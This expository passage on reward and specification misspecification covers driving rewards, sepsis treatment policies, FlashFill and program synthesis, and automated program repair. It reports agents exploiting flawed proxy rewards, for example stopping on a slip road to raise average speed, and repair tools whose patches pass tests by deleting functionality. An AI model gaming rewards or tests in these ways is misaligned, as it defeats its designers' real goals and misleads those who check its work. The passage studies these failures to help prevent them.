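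The preference test compares the total reward for different outcomes. The reward that came with the CARLA simulator in 2017 gives the agent 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed it gains. According to Knox and colleagues, the agent loses 2 for moving fully onto the pavement or into the other lane, and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1 km route that the car finishes at 60 km/h, success scores 1,003. A crash halfway scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501, which is more than the 0 for staying parked.

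Arriving safely scores about twice as much as crashing, so this fault gives the agent no reason to crash on purpose. It matters when the agent can't count on arriving safely. In thick fog, for instance, this reward favours setting out over staying parked even if a crash halfway is certain.

The indifference test measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. It finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have equal expected totals:

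G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a trip. One of the two reward functions that ranked the crash below the parked car was for crossing an intersection. Knox and colleagues estimated its totals as 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put until time runs out and −10.1 for a crash. That gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.83, so this reward favours driving as soon as the car completes slightly more than five crossings per crash. With crossings about 20 metres long, that is one collision every 0.11 km.

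The strictest of the nine reward functions broke even at about one collision per kilometre. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes about 2,000 times less often. The comparison is crude because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and a task made up of intersections and bends is more dangerous per kilometre than ordinary driving. Correcting for these differences probably wouldn't close a 2,000-fold gap, though.

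One of the seven reward functions that put the crash above the parked car came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. Without it, the count is six of eight.

### Why designers keep crash penalties small

A designer may choose a lenient collision penalty deliberately, because under a large one an agent that drives badly may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never improves. *DriveMind* (2025) describes versions of this problem in comparing its own method, which uses vision-language models, with earlier hand-written rewards. One of these penalised collisions but gave no reward for progress, and agents trained on it ended up barely moving. A parked car does best under such a reward, so this is also a designer's error, the opposite of penalising collisions too lightly. Another reward with large safety penalties produced comfortable but often overly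 cautious driving.

Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true reward to reflect an acceptable level of risk. Training would start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true weight as the agent improves. The low initial penalty would help the agent learn without remaining part of the objective.

Rewarding results instead of methods can also go wrong. A natural measure of progress is the fraction of the route completed. By this measure, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, although most passengers would surely prefer the second. A reward's terms also come in different units, and designers commonly add them using weights found by trial and error. Knox and colleagues propose putting every term in money, though people might not accept the resulting trade-offs. For deaths, the US Department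 of Transportation already had a figure, $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020.

The survey began with papers from 2021 or earlier, but hand-written driving rewards remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists bonuses for steering smoothly and pointing along the road among the usual terms. Knox and colleagues questioned this kind of shaping. Some designers have addressed the crash problem. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a collision penalty intended to dominate every other aim. Neither paper shows how overall failure rates have changed.

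The checks are laborious. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and called it impractical to search by hand for every behaviour a reward might accidentally encourage. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates some of the work by testing a formal model of the reward before training. One of its tests checks whether other rewards can offset a loss of safety reward. Other tools compare a reward function's rankings with people's preferences.

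### What experts do when the task is simple

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave experts a much easier problem than driving. A small grid with walls has food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

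The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The thirty participants were mostly doctoral students, and all had studied or used reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose the numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings. A reward of 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the score exactly, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of the participants added reward shaping.

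Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy under each submitted reward, which is close to running the perfect-learner test. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. The other 16, or 53%, failed to encode the task.

One participant set the reward to −1 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Each number is a sensible rating of its condition, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

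A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. If the agent is lucky and does not get thirsty on the way, it walks for 9 steps at a reward of 0.3 per step, eats for about 10 steps at 1 until thirst strikes, and walks back for 9 steps at −1. That earns 2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 on most steps and averages about 0.17, even if the agent gets thirsty on one step in ten and receives −1. If the food were only three steps away, the round trip would earn about 0.49 per step, so eating would be better than staying. The designer's reward values can therefore pass a test in one layout and fail in another, as we would expect from the converse to the shaping theorem.

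Booth and colleagues recorded what the participants said as they worked. When choosing rewards, 83% judged how good each condition was in itself, while about 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate over time. The algorithm maximises the total reward, so a mildly positive reward for an intermediate condition can be worth more than finishing the task if the agent can collect it indefinitely. The bicycle and the soccer robot failed for the same reason.

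Trial and error is the usual way of catching such mistakes. In a separate survey by the same team, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it for their most recent reward function. But the designer may end up fitting the reward to one learner. Among the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

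The threshold for "clearly better" was an average of 4 extra steps without hunger per 200-step episode. Some gaps were far larger. One participant abandoned a reward that gave about 28 steps without hunger per episode with one of the algorithms, and submitted one that gave 0.2.

A larger experiment without human participants supports the finding. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different settings and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Part of the difference may come from the rewards themselves, since changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best.

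The study is limited because it used a single toy task and its participants could win a performance bonus, which gave them a reason to experiment with shaping. But a real project usually has more than four numbers to choose and no exact score to check them against. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to help a particular algorithm learn. The first version then stays fixed when the algorithm changes.

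### Flaws that only stronger agents exploit

If a designer adjusts a reward until the current agent behaves well, a more capable agent may still find a flaw in it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this by building flaws in on purpose. They used simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, along with an Atari game. In each they trained agents on a flawed *proxy* reward and measured the results with a different reward that they treated as the true one. The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw:

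- **Misweighting.** The proxy contains the right terms but gives them the wrong importance, for example by penalising lane changes too little.
- **Wrong ontology.** The proxy uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time.
- **Wrong scope.** The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area, such as speed near a motorway junction instead of on the whole road.

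Rewarding average speed instead of shorter commuting time can favour blocking a car from merging. Suppose nine cars travel along a motorway at 30 metres per second, and letting a tenth merge would slow all ten to 26. If the tenth car stops on the slip road instead, the average speed is 9 × 30 / 10 = 27, so blocking it scores higher. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars a little. Larger ones stopped on the slip road, which raised the average speed but left their own passengers stuck.

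As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies: one of the four with misweighting, three of the four with the wrong ontology, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds of flaw, but the results suggest that designers have to get more than the weights right. In four of the five cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at some network size and true reward dropped sharply, so tests on smaller agents would have given little warning.

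The count also depends on whether "more capable" means a larger network or longer training. In the Atari game, one misweighted proxy did no harm as the networks grew, but training an agent on it for longer eventually reduced the true reward.

In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, even in some cases where agents exploited the proxy, so checking for a correlation would not have been enough to rule out exploitation. A correlation describes the situations that a particular policy visits, and a stronger agent may find unusual situations in which the two rewards no longer move together.

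Two of the five cases depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin simulation, the proxy measured the risk to the patient's health, and the "true" reward measured the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin, which raised the total cost. A patient who could afford the insulin might call that a success. In the pandemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because the proxy left out the political damage of acting before the public could see a threat. The traffic cases are less open to dispute, since few people would want a car to wait on a slip road indefinitely.

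## What happens when the chosen state leaves something out?

Even with a correct reward, an agent can respond only to what its state describes, as the earlier example of two merged situations showed. When an agent learns from records of people's decisions, as medical systems usually do, the records can also make a helpful action look harmful if those people could see a difference that the state leaves out.

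Suppose a state description puts 500 mildly ill and 500 severely ill patients into one category. A drug lowers the risk of death from 10% to 5% for the mildly ill and from 60% to 40% for the severely ill. Doctors can tell the groups apart, so they give the drug to 100 of the mildly ill and 400 of the severely ill. Of the 500 patients who get it, 5 + 160 = 165 die, or 33%. Of the 500 who do not, 40 + 60 = 100 die, or 20%. An agent that knows only the merged category will conclude that withholding the drug saves lives. But withholding it from everyone would raise the overall death rate from 26.5% to 35%, and giving it to everyone would lower the rate to 22.5%.

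A test that uses the same merged category does not reveal the mistake. A simulator built on that category predicts that 26.5% of patients will die if doctors keep treating half of them, which matches the records exactly. It also predicts that 20% will die if nobody gets the drug, and nothing in the merged records contradicts this. An experiment that gave the drug at random would reveal the mistake even without separating the groups, but doctors can rarely run one on critically ill patients just to check a model.

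A state can leave out a distinction in several ways, and the repairs differ:

- **A variable nobody recorded.** A doctor may notice that a patient looks worse but never enter it in the record. No reprocessing of the data can recover it.
- **Categories that are too coarse.** The data contain the distinction, but the state merges it. The designer can split the category, at the price of fewer examples in each part.
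- **Time steps that are too long.** An average over a period hides what happened within it. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts, had this fault when it averaged annual income over fortnights.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the system registered at each moment.

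The system labelled each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and the label affected how it predicted the object's path. It generally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

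The system also used an object's earlier positions in its predictions, but ignored them whenever the object's label changed. The sensors detected the woman for more than five seconds, but the system kept discarding the evidence that she was crossing the road.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
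| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, none of these predictions put her in the car's path. The system then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

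At that point another hand-written rule took effect. The designers had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system did not brake for one second, because the designers worried about false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that time. If braking within those limits still could not prevent a collision after that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to soften the impact. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

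By a rough calculation, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph within its braking limits, a distance it would cover in about 2.1 seconds at that speed. So 2.5 seconds before impact, the system still had time to stop, but it wrongly expected her to move along the next lane.

Under the perfect-learner test, the classifier and the designers share the blame. A flawless classifier would have labelled her a pedestrian throughout, and the system might then have predicted the crossing. But the designers made the prediction depend on a stable label, and the label for a person pushing a bicycle might obviously change. The NTSB traced both the wrong labels and the wrong predictions to a design that did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

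However, the Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than the design, as the probable cause. It attributed this failure to her phone, which distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

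The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

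Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the company had not fixed the problem. Afterwards, Uber changed the system to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

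### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure, but it is unclear how much of each a given patient needs. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues, applied reinforcement learning to this question.

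The team took 48 variables from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions in Boston and summarised them in four-hour steps. An algorithm then grouped similar summaries into 750 clusters, each of which became a state. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The reward was 100 if the patient survived and −100 if they died. The team used the records to estimate how likely each action was to move a patient from one state to another, then computed the policy with the highest expected reward.

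On records from about 79,000 admissions at other American hospitals, the estimated value of this policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. Deaths were also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses.

A few months earlier, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had described reasons to distrust both kinds of evidence. Komorowski and two other members of the AI Clinician team co-wrote it. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients into 100 clusters and computed a policy, then repeated the process four times, each with a different random start for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Two different treatments can be equally good, so this does not prove that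 any of the policies was harmful. But most of the recommendations depended on an arbitrary detail of the state that no doctor had chosen.

The AI Clinician's team built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the one with the best cautious estimate of its value. That is a sensible way to choose if the estimates are reliable. Nobody had tried the policies on patients, so the estimates relied on cases in which doctors had happened to act as the policy would. In the tests by Gottesman and colleagues, an average of only 25 out of 3,855 patients had records that matched the learned policy all the way through. Their stays were also unusually short. By one of these estimates, the best policy was never to treat anyone, because patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors were mostly at low risk to begin with. (The AI Clinician's evaluation allowed a 1% chance of other doses, so that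 every record counted, but records that disagreed with the policy still counted for much less.)

The finding about matching doses has a similar weakness. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted deaths against the gap between recommended and actual doses, their learned policy produced a U-shaped curve, with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. A policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment produced much the same curve. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny on the scale of the graph, so even an obviously bad policy could appear to save the patients whose actual doses matched it.

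Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, objected to the four-hour steps because blood pressure can collapse and recover within one step. Suppose a patient's hourly readings are 80, 50, 72 and 78, and a doctor gives a vasopressor at the low point. The average is 70, above the usual target of 65, so the record shows a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. An agent could learn from such records to give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

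This is a good argument, but their experiment did not test it. They built their own version of the system with one-hour steps and trained it on 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. That is worrying for their version, but we can't infer from it how often the original would do the same.

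Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, made this point in their reply and called the patient a "cherry-picked" example. They conceded that four hours was "quite coarse" and described it as a compromise with the available data. They also argued that a bias towards healthy patients would have led their system to recommend no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. For safety, they had limited the system to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

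They also reported that their model reproduced the patients' death rate, at 22.47% against an actual 22.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator in the drug example also matched the actual death rate but was badly wrong about what would happen if doctors changed their treatment. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that their system was not ready for clinical use and needed testing on new patients.

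More recent research has also looked at what doctors do with such advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) still estimates the value of the AI's recommendations from past records, but adds an experiment with critical-care physicians. Experts rated the possible treatments for each case, and the study compared how often physicians chose the best-rated treatment with how often the AI recommended it. Expert ratings are a useful check because they do not depend on the model's states, though they can still miss a variable that is absent from the case description.

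### Objectives that leave something out

The sepsis reward counted survival, which patients care about, and the disputed omissions were mostly in the state. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied omissions in the objective, asking what happens when an agent maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes people care about.

Their model makes these assumptions:

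- People's utility U depends on L attributes and increases with each of them.
- The attributes compete for limited resources, so past some point the agent can increase one only by reducing another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value, or floor.
- The proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, and increases with each one it mentions.
- The agent keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest possible value, or without end if there is no highest value.

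The theorem also needs a condition on what people value. For any level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction must lead to an impossible or bad state. Under this condition, for any fixed proxy and any u, however low, if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, the agent eventually drives utility down to u or below. This holds whatever optimisation method the agent uses. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that if the condition fails, an agent can maximise some proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

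A video site with two attributes illustrates the theorem. Let x be viewing time and y be users' well-being, on scales where zero is not the minimum. Users' limited attention imposes x + y ≤ 4, and utility is

U = −2⁻ˣ − 2⁻ʸ.

Both attributes have diminishing returns, and the best state is x = y = 2. The site starts at x = 1 and y = 3, and its designers tell the agent to maximise x alone.

| Viewing time x | Well-being y | Utility U |
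|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −64.00 |

At first the proxy works, because the site had too little viewing time. A designer who stopped checking at x = 2 would think it was a success. After that, each gain in viewing time raises utility less and each loss of well-being lowers it more. The floor on well-being determines how bad the outcome gets. If well-being could not fall below 1, the agent would stop at x = 3, where utility is the same as at the start.

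The theorem also depends on the condition on utility. If utility were x + y, the agent could trade well-being for viewing time forever and utility would stay at 4. The theorem would not apply, because states with very high x and very low y would remain possible and acceptable. But most things people value probably have diminishing returns.

This failure is a misspecification by the designer. Adding well-being to the agent's state would not help, because the agent would still have no incentive to protect it.

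Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two fixes. The first is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant. A suitable proxy can then only improve utility, but someone has to know what to hold constant. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it includes whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement for a while if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions. But in their model, the person revising the proxy sees all the attributes, so the guarantee does not cover harm to something nobody measures.

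### States learned from data or checked by experts

A designer can also train a model to produce the state instead of choosing its categories. *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Killian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of compressing sepsis patients' records into a learned representation. The researchers varied the size of the representations, compared them with established illness-severity scores, and examined the resulting treatment policies. Representations built from the sequence of a patient's measurements supported effective policy learning.

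A state that includes some history can distinguish a patient whose blood pressure is falling from one who is recovering, even if their current readings are the same. But it cannot recover a variable that nobody recorded, or a brief collapse that averaging removed from the data.

Learning the state also brings back errors from training. A model that learns to predict a patient's next measurements, for example, tends to keep whatever helps with that prediction. It may lose a rare distinction that matters for treatment, even though it had room for it and nobody chose to leave it out. This loss may be harder to find than a bad category. A doctor can look at the patients in a cluster and judge whether they belong together, but a list of learned numbers has no obvious medical meaning.

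Gottesman and colleagues recommend that clinicians check the states anyway, because no statistical test can prove that the data include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) proposes that clinicians inspect patients' trajectories to help redesign such studies repeatedly. It warns that if the state leaves out how ill patients were on arrival, an evaluation may favour never treating them, as in the drug example. A clinician would probably notice that conclusion at once. A missing variable that changes doses only slightly, or only for a small group, would be much easier to overlook, and the resulting error would again be one that people built in.

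## How do the language and template limit a program synthesizer?

A program synthesizer searches for a program that does what a user describes. Its DSL or template limits which programs it can write, just as a state description limits what a system can respond to. In *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, Gulwani, Harris and Singh (2012) found that people on Excel help forums mostly described a task by giving examples of inputs and outputs. The same research led to FlashFill, an Excel feature since 2013 that writes small programs from such examples.

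Suppose a user has a column of addresses, wants only the cities, and types "Cambridge" beside "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". FlashFill's DSL can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, join pieces together and treat different kinds of input differently. FlashFill finds the programs in this language that turn the address into the city, ranks them, and runs the top one on the other rows. Singh and Gulwani report in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* that, for this one example, more than a million expressions in the DSL extract "Cambridge" from the address.

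### Wrong rankings and missing operations

One of these expressions takes the third run of letters in the address, which gives "Cambridge" in the first row but "Los" for "512 Wir Ave,Los Angeles, CA 78911". Another takes the text between the first two commas and correctly gives "Los Angeles". Both are in the DSL and fit the example, so the result depends on which one ranks higher.

FlashFill's designers first wrote the ranking by hand, favoring small and simple programs. Such preferences are hard to write well. One Excel user wanted to turn "Roger" into "Mr. Roger", and another wanted to turn "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser". In the first task, the "r" in "Mr." should be fixed text. A program that copies the first letter of the name in lower case also fits the example, but it turns "Simon" into "Ms. Simon". In the second task, the "M" has to come from the name, or "Louis Johnson" becomes "M.Johnson".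 A rule that treats single letters as fixed text therefore works for the first task but fails on the second.

Singh and Gulwani therefore learned the ranking from solved tasks, but they still chose which program features it could use. The synthesizer found the right program from one example in 91 of 123 test tasks with the learned ranking, and in none with the hand-written one. The average number of examples needed fell from about 4.2 to 1.5.

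A ranking is soft structure, so more examples can correct it. Gulwani and colleagues' tool can also run every program that fits the examples on all the rows and highlight those where the outputs differ. In the address column, it would highlight the row with Los Angeles.

More examples do not help when the DSL lacks an operation that the task needs. In *FlashMeta*, Polozov and Gulwani describe useful tasks that FlashFill could not handle until its developers let the end of a piece of text depend on where it starts, as in "ten characters after the first digit". This was designer misspecification, because a perfect learner would have had the same problem. Highlighting disagreements between candidate programs would not reliably reveal it, since all the programs in the DSL might give the same wrong answer.

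With only one example, a user cannot easily distinguish a missing operation from a bad ranking. The DSL allows fixed text, so some program always fits, even if it only prints "Cambridge" in every row. A ranking error should disappear as the user adds examples. If an operation is missing, the search will eventually find no program, or it will find one that handles the examples through a collection of special cases.

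A designer can also restrict the search within the language. *FlashFill++*, a later system, lets the designer cut parts of the search to save time, at the risk of missing programs that the DSL can express.

### Counterexamples and templates

A programmer can often write a full specification instead of a few examples. A common method, *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*, then uses the specification to generate the examples that the search needs. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, applies this method to templates in a language called Sketch. In one very small template, y = x × ??, the gap stands for an unknown whole number, and the specification requires that y = x + x for every x. The search could go as follows:

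1. It starts with one random input, say x = 0.
2. The synthesizer picks a number that works for every input on its list. Any number works for 0, so it might pick 5.
3. A checker looks for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. It finds x = 1, where the candidate gives 5 instead of 2.
4. The synthesizer adds x = 1 to its list and tries again. Now only 2 works.
5. The checker finds no further counterexample, so the search returns y = x × 2.

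The method relies on a few well-chosen inputs to rule out the wrong programs. A few are often enough, even for large templates. For one cipher, the synthesizer found over 1,024 constants, each 32 bits long, after trying only 600 candidates. But Sketch guarantees a correct result only for inputs up to a size limit, so a program could still fail on larger ones.

The template contains the designer's idea of how to solve the problem, and that idea can be wrong. One of Solar-Lezama's templates swaps two values, x and y, without extra storage. Each of its three steps XORs x and y and stores the result in one of them. The synthesizer chooses only which variable each step overwrites, and it finds a correct order (y, then x, then y) in less than a second. If the designer had misremembered the trick and allowed only two steps, there would be four possible programs, and none would swap the values.

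When a template is small enough, the synthesizer can try every possibility and report that none meets the specification. But it cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. Programmers often specify the behaviour they want with a simple, slow version of the same program, and the synthesizer will reproduce any errors in it.

### When a richer language makes the search harder

If a DSL might lack something, the designer can add more to it. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of this on five leading synthesizers in *Overfitting in Synthesis*. They used 180 problems, each with six increasingly expressive grammars, and allowed 30 minutes per run.

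Each problem required a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true before a loop starts, stays true after every pass, and is strong enough to prove something about the result. One of the loops starts with whole numbers m and n, where 0 ≤ m ≤ n, and sets x to 0 and y to m. While x is less than n, it adds 1 to x, and then adds 1 to y if x is now greater than m. The task is to prove that y equals n at the end. The table shows how LoopInvGen, one of the five tools, did on this problem. A round is one candidate sent to the checker.

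| Grammar | What it adds | Rounds | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalities | Testing whether two values are equal | Failed | – |
| Intervals | Greater than and less than | 19 | 0.32 |
| Octagons | Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 |
| Polyhedra | Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 |
| Polynomials | Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 |
| Peano | Arbitrary integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 |

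The smallest grammar presumably failed because the proof needs inequalities. With the Polyhedra and Peano grammars, LoopInvGen eventually found the same invariant, which includes n ≥ y and y ≥ x. The loop stops only when x ≥ n, so at that point y must equal n. But the Peano grammar also let the tool try conditions such as 2y = n, which happened to fit the examples so far but had no connection to the loop. Each time, the checker had to supply another counterexample.

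Each of the five tools solved some problems with a smaller grammar but failed on them with a richer one. For instance, CVC4, one of the tools, failed on 21 such problems when the grammar gained multiplication by a constant.

Padhi and colleagues then looked for the cause in LoopInvGen by comparing pairs of successful runs on the same problem. In 65% of the pairs, the run with the richer grammar was slower. Among these slower runs, the number of rounds rose in 27%, stayed the same in 67% and fell in 6%. The researchers attribute the rise to overfitting, because the tool had more wrong programs that fitted its examples. Where the number stayed the same, the run was probably slower mainly because the tool had more programs to search through. These percentages cover one tool and leave out the runs in which it failed.

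### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Padhi and colleagues also proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem. It holds for any number of examples m. If the grammar can express more functions than there are different sequences of up to m examples that a learner could receive, then for every learner there is a solvable problem that it cannot solve from m examples, however helpful they are, but that some other learner could solve.

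The theorem covers learners that always return the same program for the same sequence of examples, so such a learner cannot return more programs than there are sequences. Suppose a program takes two yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. There are four possible input combinations and 16 possible functions. A learner that receives at most one example could receive 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 sequences, counting the empty one. It can therefore learn at most nine of the 16 functions, and it will miss at least seven if the grammar can express them all.

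A small grammar is not always the better choice. A grammar with a single function needs no examples, but it is useless for almost every problem. The theorem also describes only the worst case. The function a learner misses may be one that nobody wants, and a learner whose preferences suit its domain can miss mostly such functions.

The theorem also has a version for infinitely many possible inputs, but it applies only to grammars that can express uncountably many functions. An ordinary programming language has only countably many programs, because each is a finite text in a finite alphabet. So in practice the theorem matters when there are finitely many possible inputs, as with 32-bit numbers.

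As a remedy, the researchers ran copies of a tool in parallel with several grammars, from the smallest to the richest, and took the first solution. The tool then tended to fail less often as the richest grammar grew. The small grammar in effect becomes a soft restriction instead of a hard one, because the tool can try it quickly without ruling out the others.

The first solution is safe to accept because the checker has compared it with the full specification. For the same reason, overfitting slowed synthesis in these experiments but did not produce wrong answers. A spreadsheet user has no such checker, so a program that overfits may go straight into the spreadsheet.

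### Patches that pass the tests by deleting code

Automated program repair shows that a weak checker can accept wrong programs. GenProg, RSRepair and AE try changes to a faulty program and keep those that pass its tests. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) summarises a 2015 re-examination of their results by Qi and colleagues. Out of 105 defects, GenProg and RSRepair had each produced correct patches for 2, and AE for 3. GenProg had also produced 16 wrong patches that passed the tests, RSRepair 8 and AE 24. Because of mistakes in the original test setup, the systems had even accepted some patches that failed the tests.

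Most of the patches that did pass amounted to a single deletion of functionality. For example, if a function crashes and the tests check only that the program keeps running, removing the function can make them pass.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, to show how little the more elaborate searches had added. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) reports that Kali produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems.

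A designer might respond with a template that forbids deletions. This would have blocked most of the bad patches, but also every correct patch from GenProg, RSRepair and AE, because those were equivalent to deletions too. Deletion is sometimes the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives an example from the programming language PHP, where the developers removed an if statement and Kali's patch had the same effect.

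Better tests are a more direct remedy, and *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* cites evidence that test suites covering more of the program lead to better patches. But better tests would not always have been enough. For some defects, two later systems, SPR and Prophet, found correct patches that GenProg, RSRepair and AE could not have written, because the patches required changes outside their search space. Better tests could have rejected GenProg's bad patch for these defects without helping it find a good one, which would have exposed the designers' second error, a search space that was too limited.

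Researchers call these bad patches overfitting, treating the tests as a sample of what the programmer wants. If the tests are instead the whole specification, the same patches result from the designer's misspecification, since even a perfect search would accept them. Either way, someone has to add the requirement that the tests leave out.

### Proving that the language contains no solution

When a search runs for hours without finding a program, the designer wants to know whether to wait longer or change the language. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Hu, Breck and colleagues, 2019) presents NOPE, a tool that can sometimes prove that a problem is *unrealizable*, meaning that no program in the grammar meets the specification.

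One of their examples asks for the larger of two numbers, x and y, in a grammar with only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. There are infinitely many expressions in this grammar, so nobody can check them one by one. But each has the form ax + by + c, and four inputs are enough to rule them all out:

- For x = 0 and y = 0 the answer should be 0, so c = 0.
- For x = 1 and y = 0 the answer should be 1, so a = 1.
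- For x = 0 and y = 1 the answer should be 1, so b = 1.
- For x = 1 and y = 1 the answer should be 1, but a + b + c = 2.

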